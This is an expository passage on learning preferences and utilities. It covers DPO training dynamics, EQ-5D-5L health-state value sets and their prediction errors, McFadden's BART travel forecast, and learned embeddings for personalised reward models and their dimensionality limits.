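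Researchers still disagree about why the preferred answer's probability can fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the drop to pairs of similar answers, which it says result from how developers build preference data sets. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) instead describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer concentrates probability on the answers the model already favours, so even the preferred answer can become less likely. This effect grows during training as rejected answers become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar shift in ordinary logistic regression with several classes, and proposes reducing the downward pressure on a rejected answer once it is very unlikely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the drop to a few outlier tokens within an answer. These accounts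 are compatible, since the answers in a pair can be similar and the rejected one also improbable.

When training lowers the probability of a preferred answer, the harm depends on how many other good answers there are. A polite reply has many acceptable wordings, so the probability one wording loses may well go to another. In mathematics, few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

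## How well do hand-chosen attributes predict the value of outcomes nobody rated?

Health services that decide which treatments to pay for need utilities for thousands of health states, far more than any survey can ask about. Health economists therefore describe each state by a few attributes and fit a utility to those. Market researchers do the same with products, using attributes such as price, size or colour, and call the method conjoint analysis. Both methods produce an embedding whose features people chose by hand. Because the fitted health utilities guide spending, researchers have often tested them on states left out of the fit.

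Much of this work uses the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire with five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each attribute has five levels, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do the activity), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Each state is written as five digits, one per attribute in the order above. Full health is 11111, and 23514 means slight problems with walking, moderate problems with self-care, inability to do usual activities, no pain or discomfort, and severe anxiety or depression.

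### Adding up the attributes

An additive utility gives a number to each level of each attribute and adds the numbers up:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u₅(x₅)

To write this as a linear utility on vectors, we give every level of every attribute its own coordinate, which is 1 if the state has that level and 0 otherwise. This is a one-hot encoding of each attribute instead of each outcome. If "no problems" is the baseline for each attribute, there are 4 × 5 = 20 coefficients to estimate.

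Yang, Katumba and colleagues (2021), in *Developing the EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Uganda Using the 'Lite' Protocol*, estimated these coefficients on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The value of 23514 is

1 − (0.073 + 0.110 + 0.306 + 0 + 0.235) = 0.276

If we keep all 25 coordinates, the inner product of two states is the number of attributes on which they have the same level. The states 23514 and 23511 match on four attributes, so we can learn a lot about one from a judgement about the other.

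Entering each level as a number from 1 to 5 would leave only five coefficients, but it would treat every step within an attribute as equally bad. The steps are unequal in the Ugandan data, where the four levels of pain subtract 0.082, 0.138, 0.580 and 0.798. Going from moderate to severe pain therefore lowers the value about eight times as much as going from slight to moderate.

Adding is justified only if the attributes don't affect each other's value. Decision theorists state this condition as indifference between any two lotteries that give the levels of each attribute the same probabilities. Suppose one coin toss leads to either full health or a state with both extreme pain and an inability to walk (51151), while another leads to either the inability to walk alone (51111) or the extreme pain alone (11151). Both tosses give a 50% chance of each problem, and they differ only in whether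 the problems occur together. With the Ugandan coefficients, both have an expected utility of 0.413. Someone might still prefer the first toss because extreme pain would keep them in bed anyway, in which case their utility isn't additive.

### When attributes interact

The standard fix is to add an interaction term, which is 1 only when two particular levels occur together, like the earlier "both at once" feature for ice cream. The EQ-5D-5L has ten pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 such combinations, so all the pairwise interactions add 160 coefficients. Interactions among three, four and five attributes add another 2,944. The table below also counts coefficients for the SF-6D, a similar description with six attributes and 18,000 states.

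| Model | EQ-5D-5L | SF-6D |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 25 |
| Additive plus all pairwise interactions | 180 | 284 |
| All interactions | 3,124 | 17,999 |

In the last row, every state except full health has a free number of its own, so the model is a one-hot table again.

Generalised additive utility, introduced by the economist Peter Fishburn, lies between these extremes. It adds up functions of groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) gives the condition that justifies it: the person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that, for every group, give each combination of levels the same probability. With one attribute per group, this is the additive condition, and with a single group that contains every attribute, it permits any utility function. For health, we might let usual activities interact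 with mobility and with pain, and leave the other two attributes separate. That model has 20 + 2 × 16 = 52 coefficients.

Overlapping groups make it harder to ask a person about one group at a time. In the health example, we could add 0.1 to the mobility-and-activities function whenever usual activities are at level 4, subtract 0.1 from the activities-and-pain function in the same cases, and leave every utility unchanged. As *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out, the same utility has infinitely many decompositions like this, so the value of a group on its own has no fixed meaning. Fishburn solved the problem by expressing the utility of any outcome through the utilities of certain other complete outcomes. For severe problems with mobility, usual activities and pain, this gives

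u(41441) = u(41411) + u(11441) − u(11411)

A respondent can value each state on the right. The subtraction is there because the first two terms both include the severe problems with usual activities.

### Three thousand states from about ninety

Most EQ-5D-5L studies measure values by time trade-off. A respondent imagines living in a state for ten years and says how many years of full health would be equally good. If the answer is six, the state's value is 0.6. For a state that seems worse than death, the respondent compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with a shorter, entirely healthy life. If five healthy years would be equally good, the value is −0.5. Respondents trade years instead of risks, so the lottery condition supports adding the attributes' contributions only if time trade-off values agree with utilities measured by lotteries. Testing how well the sums predict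 the values of unrated states gives better evidence.

Yang and colleagues interviewed 545 people and excluded 53 for severe inconsistencies, such as giving a clearly better state a much lower value. The other 492 valued 20 states each, which produced 9,840 valuations of 91 states. To test a model, the team removed one state, refitted the coefficients, predicted the missing state's average value, and repeated this for every state. The chosen 20-coefficient model had a mean absolute error of 0.086 and a root-mean-square error of 0.120, on a scale where the fitted values run from −1.116 to 1.

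A one-hot table can only assign a default value to a state that nobody valued. If that default were the average over all 3,125 states, the root-mean-square error would be about 0.4, judging by the spread of the Ugandan value set. Using the attributes therefore removes roughly 70% of the error, with valuations of 3% of the states.

The remaining error is large enough to matter. Over ten years in a health state, an error of 0.086 in the state's value equals almost a year of full health. Sampling error probably explains little of this. Each state had about 100 valuations, so if individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, the observed averages have a standard error of about 0.05. Removing that noise would only reduce the root-mean-square error from 0.12 to 0.11.

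The Norwegian study had more respondents and a smaller model. Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024), in *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, used 12,370 time trade-off valuations of 86 states by 1,237 people, along with 8,659 choices between pairs of states. Their preferred model has eight coefficients. Five are the costs of level 5 on each attribute, and three are the fractions of that cost that apply at levels 2, 3 and 4, which are 0.152, 0.317 and 0.775 for every attribute. For 15432, this gives

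1 − (0.206 + 0.179 × 0.775 + 0.391 × 0.317 + 0.472 × 0.152) = 0.460

This model adds up separate contributions from the attributes, with no interactions, although researchers call it multiplicative. Its mean absolute error was 0.058 and its root-mean-square error was 0.076, slightly lower than those of the 20-coefficient versions. In both countries, the mean absolute error was about 4% of the range of fitted values.

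In Uganda, too, the eight-coefficient model had the smallest error on single omitted states, 0.081. Yang and colleagues nevertheless chose the 20-coefficient model because its mean error on mild states was 0.010 instead of 0.020. *Cross-Attribute Level Effects Models for Modeling Modified 5-Level Version of EQ-5D* notes that the smaller model has also predicted omitted states better in earlier EQ-5D-5L data. With so few states valued, a model with a somewhat wrong restriction can predict omitted states better than one with a dozen more coefficients.

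### Could these studies detect interactions?

Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, interviewed 996 people for an English study that used a 20-coefficient model. Critics complained that the study valued only 86 states and ignored interactions. When Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) planned a replacement in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, they replied that they knew of no evidence from existing data that interactions between particular levels were needed, and that estimating all of them would require an unmanageable number of states.

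The lack of evidence for interactions is roughly what we would expect whether or not they exist, because researchers selected the states so that an additive model could be estimated well. The averages for 86 states can determine at most 86 coefficients, and a model with every pairwise interaction has 180. Small errors on omitted states are more reassuring, because a strong and widespread interaction would make those errors larger. But an interaction confined to a few combinations would affect few of the test states.

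Rowen and colleagues planned to test one extra term for having more than one attribute at a severe or extreme level. This is a sensible compromise, since it adds one coefficient instead of 160 and covers the states where interactions seem most likely. They also added 16 states to the usual 86, citing evidence that more states improve predictions while more valuations per state do not. This fits the estimate above that sampling noise is a small part of the error.

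The finished study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), interviewed 1,200 people and put the worst state at −0.567. *EQ-5D population norms for England* applied both the new values and the older English ones to the answers of 7,169 people in a 2017 health survey. The average scores were 0.891 and 0.885, but among people who described their health as very bad, they were 0.243 and 0.313, mainly because the two sets value pain differently. Most people in a general survey are fairly healthy, so a close match in the overall average is weak evidence that the two sets agree on severe states.

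NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted the new method in 2026. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned that the change could restrict access to medicines that improve quality of life without extending life.

### Averages and individuals

These value sets all describe the average preferences of a population. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) is more relevant to learning one person's utility. It used an online survey to build a separate EQ-5D-5L value set for each of 874 people, then asked each person to make three more choices that were not used in the fit. The personal value sets predicted 78% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

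That is useful accuracy from one short survey, but more than a fifth of the predictions were wrong. Some of those errors must come from people's inconsistency. Others may come from interactions between attributes, and three choices per person are too few to tell the two apart. Preferences also varied greatly between people, and demographic characteristics such as age and sex explained only a small part of the variation, so they are a poor substitute for asking each person.

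### One coefficient per health state

The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, uses a one-hot encoding instead. Survey respondents read descriptions of two hypothetical people in different states of health and choose the healthier one. The 2015 edition covered 235 states (*The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*). A probit regression, which is Thurstone's model, then estimates one coefficient for each state.

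These surveys aren't limited to a fixed list of attributes or an additive rule, but they need separate data for each state. By the earlier estimate of 100 comparisons per free number, 235 states take about 23,000 comparisons. This is feasible because recent editions draw on more than 60,000 members of the public, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. The 1996 edition was criticized for relying on ten health experts. The same method would take over 300,000 comparisons for the EQ-5D-5L and 1.8 million for the SF-6D.

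A new state also requires a new survey. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* extended the method in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its 255 states included 43 new ones, and respondents had to judge each new state.

Comparisons also leave the scale to be fixed separately. The study's disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death, and answers to "which person is healthier?" don't establish either end. To set the scale, the European team tried extra questions about the worth of different health programmes and, as an alternative, a nonparametric regression. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* reports weights from paired comparisons that had a correlation of 0.80 with the global ones for the same 220 states. Yet 101 of the global weights were below 0.1, and none of the Korean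 ones were. The two sets of weights are largely consistent about which states are worse, but they differ on how bad a mild state is.

### A Gaussian process over the attributes

Samer Kharroubi, Anthony O'Hagan and John Brazier proposed a model that uses attributes without assuming that their effects add together. They applied it to the SF-6D, which describes 18,000 health states. A British survey had valued 249 of them using the standard gamble, a lottery question like the earlier one about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

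*Bayesian nonparametric estimation of EQ-5D utilities for United States* gives the formula for respondent j's valuation of state x:

y = 1 − αⱼ(1 − u(x)) + noise

Here u is the population's utility function, and αⱼ scales the distance from full health to account for respondents who find every illness worse or milder than average. The model treats u as a Gaussian process over the attribute levels, so u can depart from the additive formula where the data support a departure.

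An example with invented figures gives a sense of how much accuracy one close neighbour can add. Suppose that true values typically differ from the additive prediction by 0.08, and that each observed average has a sampling error of 0.05. If one state's observed average is 0.10 above its additive prediction, and its departure has a correlation of 0.8 with a neighbouring state's, the Gaussian process raises the neighbour's predicted value by 0.06. The neighbour's typical error falls from 0.08 to 0.06.

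If the 249 valued states were scattered at random, only about one SF-6D state in eight would be a single step on a single attribute away from any of them. For the rest, the Gaussian process can improve on an additive model only if departures from additivity extend over several levels and attributes, so that many distant valuations together provide a useful correction. Otherwise, it predicts roughly what an additive model would.

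The model can also use information from other people. *Modeling SF-6D Health Utilities* (Kharroubi, 2021) used the British valuations as prior information for a Lebanese value set based on only 49 states. *Valuation of preference-based measures* did the same for Hong Kong, where 582 people had valued 197 states. The comments on Kirchner's post suggested a similar approach, learning from many people first and then adjusting to the individual.

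### A forecast for a new railway

Omitted health states test a model on outcomes that people could have valued. In the early 1970s, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened in San Francisco, the economist Daniel McFadden set a harder test when he tried to predict how many commuters would use it.

Planners at the time divided a city into zones and modelled the flows between them by analogy with gravity, so that more people travel between large zones that are close together. Such a model has little to say about a new kind of transport. McFadden instead described each way of getting to work by attributes such as the walk to the stop and the waiting time, and estimated how individual travellers weighed them. The chance of choosing option i is

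P(i) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(1)) + … + exp(u(m)))

where m is the number of options. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Nobody had yet travelled by BART, but it has a walk, a wait and a fare like any bus, so weights learned from existing travel also gave it a utility.

McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports the results for journeys to work.

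| Way of travelling | Predicted share | Actual share | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%, based loosely on gravity models "with a dollop of BART boosterism", in McFadden's words. The attribute model was clearly better, although its famous match for BART makes it look more precise than it was. Its four predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and its forecast for buses was more than a fifth too high.

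McFadden also concedes that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. Errors in different weights can cancel in one total, as they seem to have done here, but still distort other decisions based on the same weights, such as where to put a station or a car park. The result is good evidence that attributes can predict preferences for a new option, but a single forecast can't show how often they do so this accurately.

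### Choosing the attributes

Someone has to choose the attributes before fitting the weights, and even the wording of an attribute can affect its weight. Anxiety or depression is the most important attribute in the Norwegian value set and the least important in the Ugandan one. Yang and colleagues suggest a cultural explanation, since the Luganda phrase for it doesn't name a native concept and showing signs of mental illness is traditionally taboo. We can't tell from the coefficient whether the low weight reflects what Ugandans value, how they understood the phrase, or what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

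An attribute that is missing from the list is a more serious problem. The EQ-5D-5L has no question about eyesight, so a blind person who reports no problems on the five attributes gets the same value, 1, as someone in full health. Adding respondents would not correct this error, and the tests on omitted states would not reveal it, because none of the states mention sight. Researchers have to suspect that an attribute is missing before they can ask about it. *Cross-Attribute Level Effects Models for Modeling Modified 5-Level Version of EQ-5D* describes a study in which 600 students valued states from several versions of the questionnaire, one of which added vision as an attribute.

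## How can the vectors be learned from data?

A computer can learn the coordinates from data, so people do not have to think of every attribute that matters. The learned coordinates can reflect differences between outcomes that nobody has named.

The obvious method is to treat the vectors as unknowns, like the weights, and adjust both to fit the person's comparisons. With one person and a separate free vector for each outcome, this is no better than a one-hot table, because changing an outcome's vector can give it any utility. Learned vectors help only when several outcomes or several people share part of the model.

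### Categories in a travel survey

Arkoudi and colleagues' study of travel choices shows how easily the sharing can be lost. They object that a one-hot encoding of occupation ignores similarities that a human can see. University students, high-school pupils and primary-school pupils are all in education, so they resemble each other more than any of them resembles an employee.

One proposal is to learn a vector for each category together with the rest of the utility function. The data are 9,036 choices between train, car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train. Twelve variables, such as trip purpose and age group, have 81 categories in total, and each category gets a vector with one coordinate for each way of travelling. These vectors describe travellers and trips rather than outcomes, but vectors for outcomes can be trained in the same way.

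The table converts their log-likelihoods into the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the options travellers chose. Giving each of the three options equal probability would score 0.33.

| Model | Parameters | Training choices | Test choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hand-written utility | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One-hot categories | 130 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Embedded categories | 260 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
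| One-hot categories into 100 hidden units | 1,606 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Embedded categories, plus 15 hidden units | 845 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The one-hot and embedding models can represent the same utilities, even though the embedding seems to beat the one-hot encoding easily. The one-hot model has a separate coefficient for each combination of category and way of travelling. The embedding model replaces these coefficients with 81 × 3 = 243 free values and multiplies each by a positive weight for its variable. Nothing in the embedding model links the values for student and pupil, so the two models fit the training choices equally well.

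The difference on the test choices must therefore come from how the models were fitted. Arkoudi and colleagues attribute the one-hot model's poor test result to overfitting, which they discouraged in the embedding by using dropout, randomly setting a fifth of its values to zero at each training step. But fitting 130 coefficients to 7,234 independent choices should normally lower the log-likelihood on a test set of this size by about 30 points, and the one-hot model lost about 700. A few rare categories with extreme coefficients could account for the rest, since confident mistakes lower log-likelihood sharply. The last two rows are a fairer test, and there the embedding has a modest advantage, matching the accuracy of one-hot inputs with about half the parameters.

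### Sharing one embedding among many people

Researchers now routinely learn an embedding from many people's preferences and fit only the weights to each person, as a commenter on Kirchner's post suggested. In the usual form, person i has the utility

uᵢ(x) = wᵢ · φ(x)

where the encoder φ, typically a neural network, computes the outcome's vector and is the same for everyone. If the people who like one dish also tend to like another, training can fit both facts cheaply by placing the two dishes close together.

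The vectors can be learned only if people have different weights. Suppose everyone has the weights (2, 1). Mushroom risotto at (1, 0) and a very beefy dish at (0, 2) then both have utility 2, so no amount of data on these people's choices can distinguish the two dishes. A person with weights (1, 2) values them at 1 and 4, so adding that person's choices to the data reveals the difference. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies how much diversity among users is needed for learning in this kind of model.

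A model that ignores the differences has the opposite problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model trained on both gives the two answers nearly equal scores, which suits neither user.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideal-point model to this problem. A network places outputs in a shared space, and each user's point in that space is a weighted average of K prototype points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. *PAL* learns the network and the prototypes from all users' comparisons, but learns each user's weights only from that user's comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the network and prototypes fixed and learns only the K weights.

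In the dinner example, suppose there are two prototypes, one at mushroom risotto (1, 0) and one at stew (0, 1). A user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 on these prototypes is at (0.7, 0.3). The squared distances from the user are 0.10 to beef risotto, 0.18 to mushroom risotto and 0.98 to stew, so the user likes beef risotto most and stew least. Because the weights add up to 1, either one is enough to describe the user's whole taste.

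The drawback is that every user has to lie among the prototypes. In this example, all users lie on the line between mushroom risotto and stew, and no point on that line is closer to a green salad at (0, 0) than to both of those dishes. The model therefore can't represent anyone whose favourite is the salad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method won't generalise to new users outside the region that the prototypes span, and suggest adding prototypes over time.

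They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using simulated users, most of whom prefer longer summaries and the rest shorter ones. After ten comparisons from each new user, the method predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, close to the 92.8% for users in the training data. An earlier personalised method reached 91% for users in the training data but only 55% for new users, because it treats all new users alike. This is an easy test of adaptation, since the method only has to work out from ten comparisons which of two groups a user belongs to.

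These figures come from a second version of the method, in which an output's score is the inner product of its vector and the user's, and the user's vector can depend on the prompt. The ideal-point version was slightly less accurate at predicting human choices between generated images (69.3% against 71.1%). On these choices, the method could beat a leading image reward model even when all users shared one prototype. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little personal variation, because strict instructions encourage all the raters to apply the same criteria. When they added variation artificially, by tinting images red or blue for two groups with opposite tastes, accuracy was 95.2% with personalisation and 75.4% without it.

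They also prove that the number of comparisons needed per user grows roughly with K instead of with D, the number of coordinates in the original representation. The proof assumes a linear network and at least on the order of D² users. For D = 1,000 that is on the order of a million people, so learning the shared part of the model may require a lot of data even when learning each individual's part requires little.

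### Fitting the personal part

When someone has made only a few comparisons, it makes sense to start from what other people want. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which is about image generation, writes each user's weights as G + b, where G is common to everyone and b is the user's deviation from it. A penalty on the size of b keeps it near 0 until the user's choices give enough evidence for a larger deviation. Training alternates between fitting the weights with the scoring network fixed and improving the network with the weights fixed.

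*One Adapts to Any* (2026) models a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions. It learns good starting weights common to all users instead of using an explicit deviation term. Training takes a few gradient steps from these weights on some of a user's comparisons, checks the resulting weights on that user's other comparisons, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same few steps would have worked better.

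Another option is to fit one scorer per group of people. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* because regulators may require a manufacturer to validate every version of a device such as a powered exoskeleton. They first train an encoder, without preference labels, to predict how a robot's state will change after each action. They then freeze the encoder and alternate between assigning each user to the group whose scorer best fits that user's "good" and "bad" labels and retraining each group's scorer. Each scorer's training also gives a small weight to users outside its group, so that a scorer for a small group doesn't overfit.

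Thirty simulated users, each with a different mixture of three criteria such as stability and energy efficiency, labelled 50 to 100 pieces of robot movement each. Replacing the pretrained encoder with an ordinary network lowered satisfaction with the robots' eventual behaviour from 0.65 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over users and four types of robot. The pretraining therefore helped, though a real person's criteria may depend less neatly on how a body moves.

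A model can also adapt to a person without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a transformer that takes a person's past comparisons as input and predicts the next one. It multiplies each answer (+1 or −1) by the difference between the two outcomes' vectors, averages the results, and applies a linear map that it learned from other people. They prove that its predictions can stay wrong for some people however many comparisons it is given.

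However, this average levels off as preferences get stronger. With a single feature on which the two options always differ by 1, the average approaches tanh(w/2), which is 0.46 for someone with weight 1 and 0.96 for someone with weight 4. A linear map that is right for the first person predicts an 89% chance that the second will make a choice they actually make 98% of the time.

Sun, Xu and Wei conclude that binary choices aren't enough, and add response times, which carry information about how strong a preference is. However, their theorem covers only a network with one layer of linear attention. Ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's weights from enough of the same comparisons, provided they vary along every feature. So the result supports changing the fitting procedure as much as it supports collecting response times.

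### Asking which outcomes are alike

A choice reveals only the features that matter to that choice. Someone carrying an empty mug past a laptop doesn't care about spills, so their preferences contain no evidence that distance from the laptop ever matters. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore ask about similarity first. A person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike. If x and y are the vectors of the chosen pair and z is the vector of the odd one out, the loss is

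max(0, d(x, y) − d(x, z) + m) + max(0, d(y, x) − d(y, z) + m)

where d is the squared distance and m is a margin. The loss is 0 once both members of the pair are closer to each other than to the third item by at least the margin.

For the dinners, suppose that m = 1 and a person says that the two risottos are most alike. The squared distances are 0.4 between the risottos, 0.8 between beef risotto and stew, and 2 between mushroom risotto and stew. The first term of the loss is 0 and the second is 0.4 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.6, so training moves beef risotto towards mushroom risotto and away from stew. If the person had paired the two beef dishes instead, the loss would have been 1.4 and training would have moved beef risotto towards stew and away from mushroom risotto. Once the embedding is ready, ordinary comparisons can be used to train a utility function on it.

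Bobu and colleagues first tried this with simulated people, whose preferences depended on four features of a robot arm's movement that had to be learned from 2,037 raw numbers. With 100 similarity answers, the resulting utilities predicted preferences no better than chance. With 1,000, they predicted preferences better than utilities built on any of the alternative embeddings. Embeddings trained on the same number of preference answers often did worse than a random, untrained network. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that happen to correlate with the answers, and that these wrong features are a worse starting point than having no learned features.

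They then asked ten people to answer 100 similarity questions each. The shared embedding predicted the two relevant features, distance from the table and from the laptop, about twice as well as a random one. It also improved predictions of people's preferences, and an embedding built from nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth. But the experimenters had told the participants about both features beforehand. Some people also found it hard to decide which movements were alike when the two features led to different answers, because they had to weigh one feature against the other. Similarity judgements may therefore depend on preferences more than the method assumes.

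### Recording a whole sequence

A robot's movement, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) studies robots that first imitate an expert and then improve through comparisons of trajectories. For tasks with few states and actions, it represents each state and action as a one-hot vector and combines these into a vector for the trajectory. The table gives the number of coordinates for a task with five states, four actions and eight steps.

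| What the vector records | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Every state and action, in order | 72 |
| How often each state and action occurred | 9 |
| How often each state occurred | 5 |
| Final state only | 5 |

The outcomes here are trajectories, and two trajectories that pass through the same state share a coordinate, so none of these is a one-hot encoding of the outcomes. A one-hot encoding would need millions of coordinates even for this small task. The shorter vectors need fewer comparisons but discard information. For example, the second encoding gives the same vector whether the robot takes a detour at the start or at the end.

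Macuglia and colleagues used the second encoding in one task and the third in another, so their results don't show which is better. They also compared three encodings on a two-jointed robot arm with continuous states, using simulated preferences. Learning was fastest with an encoding tailored to the task, which recorded the average squared distance to the target and size of the actions. An average of all states and actions came second, slightly ahead of the final state alone. The true reward penalised harsh movements using squared quantities, which a linear utility on a plain average can't reproduce. The two general encodings therefore couldn't distinguish between some good policies, even with more preference comparisons.

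### Language models as encoders

A language model already has an encoder, which turns the text so far into a hidden vector. A final matrix turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the matrix with the linear scoring layer described earlier. They usually then train the whole network with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the embedding reflects both the original training text and the human comparisons. The resulting encoder accepts any text, although similar texts need not have similar value.

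Razin and colleagues also tested a variant with no separate scoring layer. They asked the language model whether the answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their main conclusions held for this variant too.

Reward models can be less accurate on text that differs from their training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly when the prompts and answers resembled its training data. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered this to 70.3%, and replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost about 9% of its advantage over guessing with the translated prompts and about 30% with the altered answers. But random words can also make a good answer worse, in which case the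 original preference may no longer be correct.

Razin and colleagues trained reward models on general chat data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on mathematics and code. The usual reward models had done better than implicit ones on reworded answers, but on these new subjects the implicit models did as well or better. A hidden vector seems to be more useful for recognising the same content in other words than for judging new kinds of content.

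### How many dimensions are enough?

The hidden vectors in language models have thousands of coordinates, while Chen and colleagues' simulated Reddit users needed two prototypes. One dimension is always enough to represent one person's ranking of a fixed list of outcomes, because the outcomes can be placed in order of utility, and the only thing left to learn is where each one belongs. The number of dimensions matters when many people share the same outcome vectors.

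The number of dimensions an ideal-point model needs can grow with the number of people and outcomes. Suppose three people rank three dinners A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so that each dinner is someone's last choice. If the dinners and the people's ideal points lie on a line, the middle dinner is nearer to each person's ideal point than at least one of the other two. It can't be anyone's last choice, so one dimension isn't enough. In general, k people whose rankings rotate k outcomes in this way need at least k − 1 dimensions.

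Two simple constructions give upper limits on the number of dimensions needed. The first gives each of the A outcomes a one-hot vector. This can represent any set of rankings, because each person ranks the outcomes by the coordinates of their own point. The vectors span only A − 1 dimensions, as with the three dinners, whose one-hot vectors form a flat triangle. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes the second, which uses one dimension per person by giving each person an axis that encodes their ranking.

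Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved in 2007 that these constructions use almost as few dimensions as possible. As Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) state the theorem in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, an ideal-point model needs either min(I − 1, A − 1) or min(I, A − 1) dimensions, depending on A and I, to represent every possible set of rankings of A outcomes by I people. If there are at least as many people as outcomes, both formulas give A − 1, so in the worst case an embedding that fits everyone needs as many dimensions as the one-hot vectors span.

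With three people and eight outcomes, I − 1 dimensions aren't always enough. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný et al., 2025) describes a pattern in which everyone ranks the same outcome fifth, and each of the other seven outcomes is preferred to it by a different group of one, two or all three people. In a plane, we can draw a circle around each person's point that passes through the shared fifth choice. The outcomes this person prefers to it are inside the circle. The seven groups therefore require seven different regions inside the circles, and the area outside them all is an eighth. But three circles that pass through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions, so the pattern needs a third dimension.

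Thorburn and colleagues ask how often such failures occur if every ranking is equally likely. They calculate the chance that a rotating pattern appears somewhere in the data. If 100 people rank four dinners at random, their formula gives at least a 94% chance that no arrangement in a plane fits everyone. The true chance is even closer to 100%, because a plane allows at most 18 of the 24 possible orders and 100 random rankings would almost certainly include more than that. The share of possible rankings that can fit shrinks quickly as the number of outcomes grows. For ten outcomes, a formula that Dvořák and colleagues cite allows at most 916 of the 3.6 million possible rankings in two dimensions and 342,964 in five.

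A model that can't represent someone's ranking exactly may still come close. Thorburn and colleagues therefore also derive a lower bound on the error for a new person with a random ranking, once the embedding has been fitted to enough varied rankings to use up its capacity. In some cases, even the closest ranking the model can represent misorders at least 7% of pairs on average. The true error could be considerably higher because the bound is loose.

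### Random rankings and real ones

Random rankings are close to the worst case for an embedding because they contain no pattern for the shared coordinates to capture. If all rankings are equally likely, we can't use someone's preference for mushroom risotto over stew to predict whether they prefer ordinary beef risotto to soupy beef risotto. With 1,000 dinners and a million people with random rankings, an exact fit would almost certainly need hundreds of dimensions. If those people differed only in how much they like risotto and how much they like beef, two dimensions would be enough for any number of dinners. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences aren't uniformly distributed and say it's unclear how this would change their bounds.

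Real preferences rarely fit two dimensions exactly. Dvořák and colleagues cite earlier work which found that at least 91.5% of the elections in PrefLib, a public collection of rankings, have no exact ideal-point representation in a plane. This is fairly weak evidence against small embeddings, because three unusual voters can rule out an exact fit for an election with thousands, and a low-dimensional model could still predict nearly every vote. But the errors can also be large, as they were for the two-dimensional positions in Jamieson and Nowak's experiment with sounds.

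Calculating the required number of dimensions directly is rarely practical. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Peters, 2016) proves that deciding whether a set of rankings fits exactly in a fixed number of dimensions is NP-hard for any number above one, and that some rankings that do fit need extremely precise coordinates. It is easier to add dimensions until predictions of held-out choices stop improving, and Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-validation to choose the number of prototypes. The number selected depends on the amount of data as well as on people's tastes, because each extra dimension adds a weight to estimate for every person.

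All these limits assume that a person always prefers the nearer outcome. A more flexible utility function can represent more preferences with the same vectors. For example, Alice's utility for room temperature has three peaks along a single dimension. Thorburn and colleagues leave open how far their bounds apply when a neural network is trained together with the embedding it reads, since the network might learn the exceptions that distance alone can't represent.

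## When does similarity in the encoding mislead about value?

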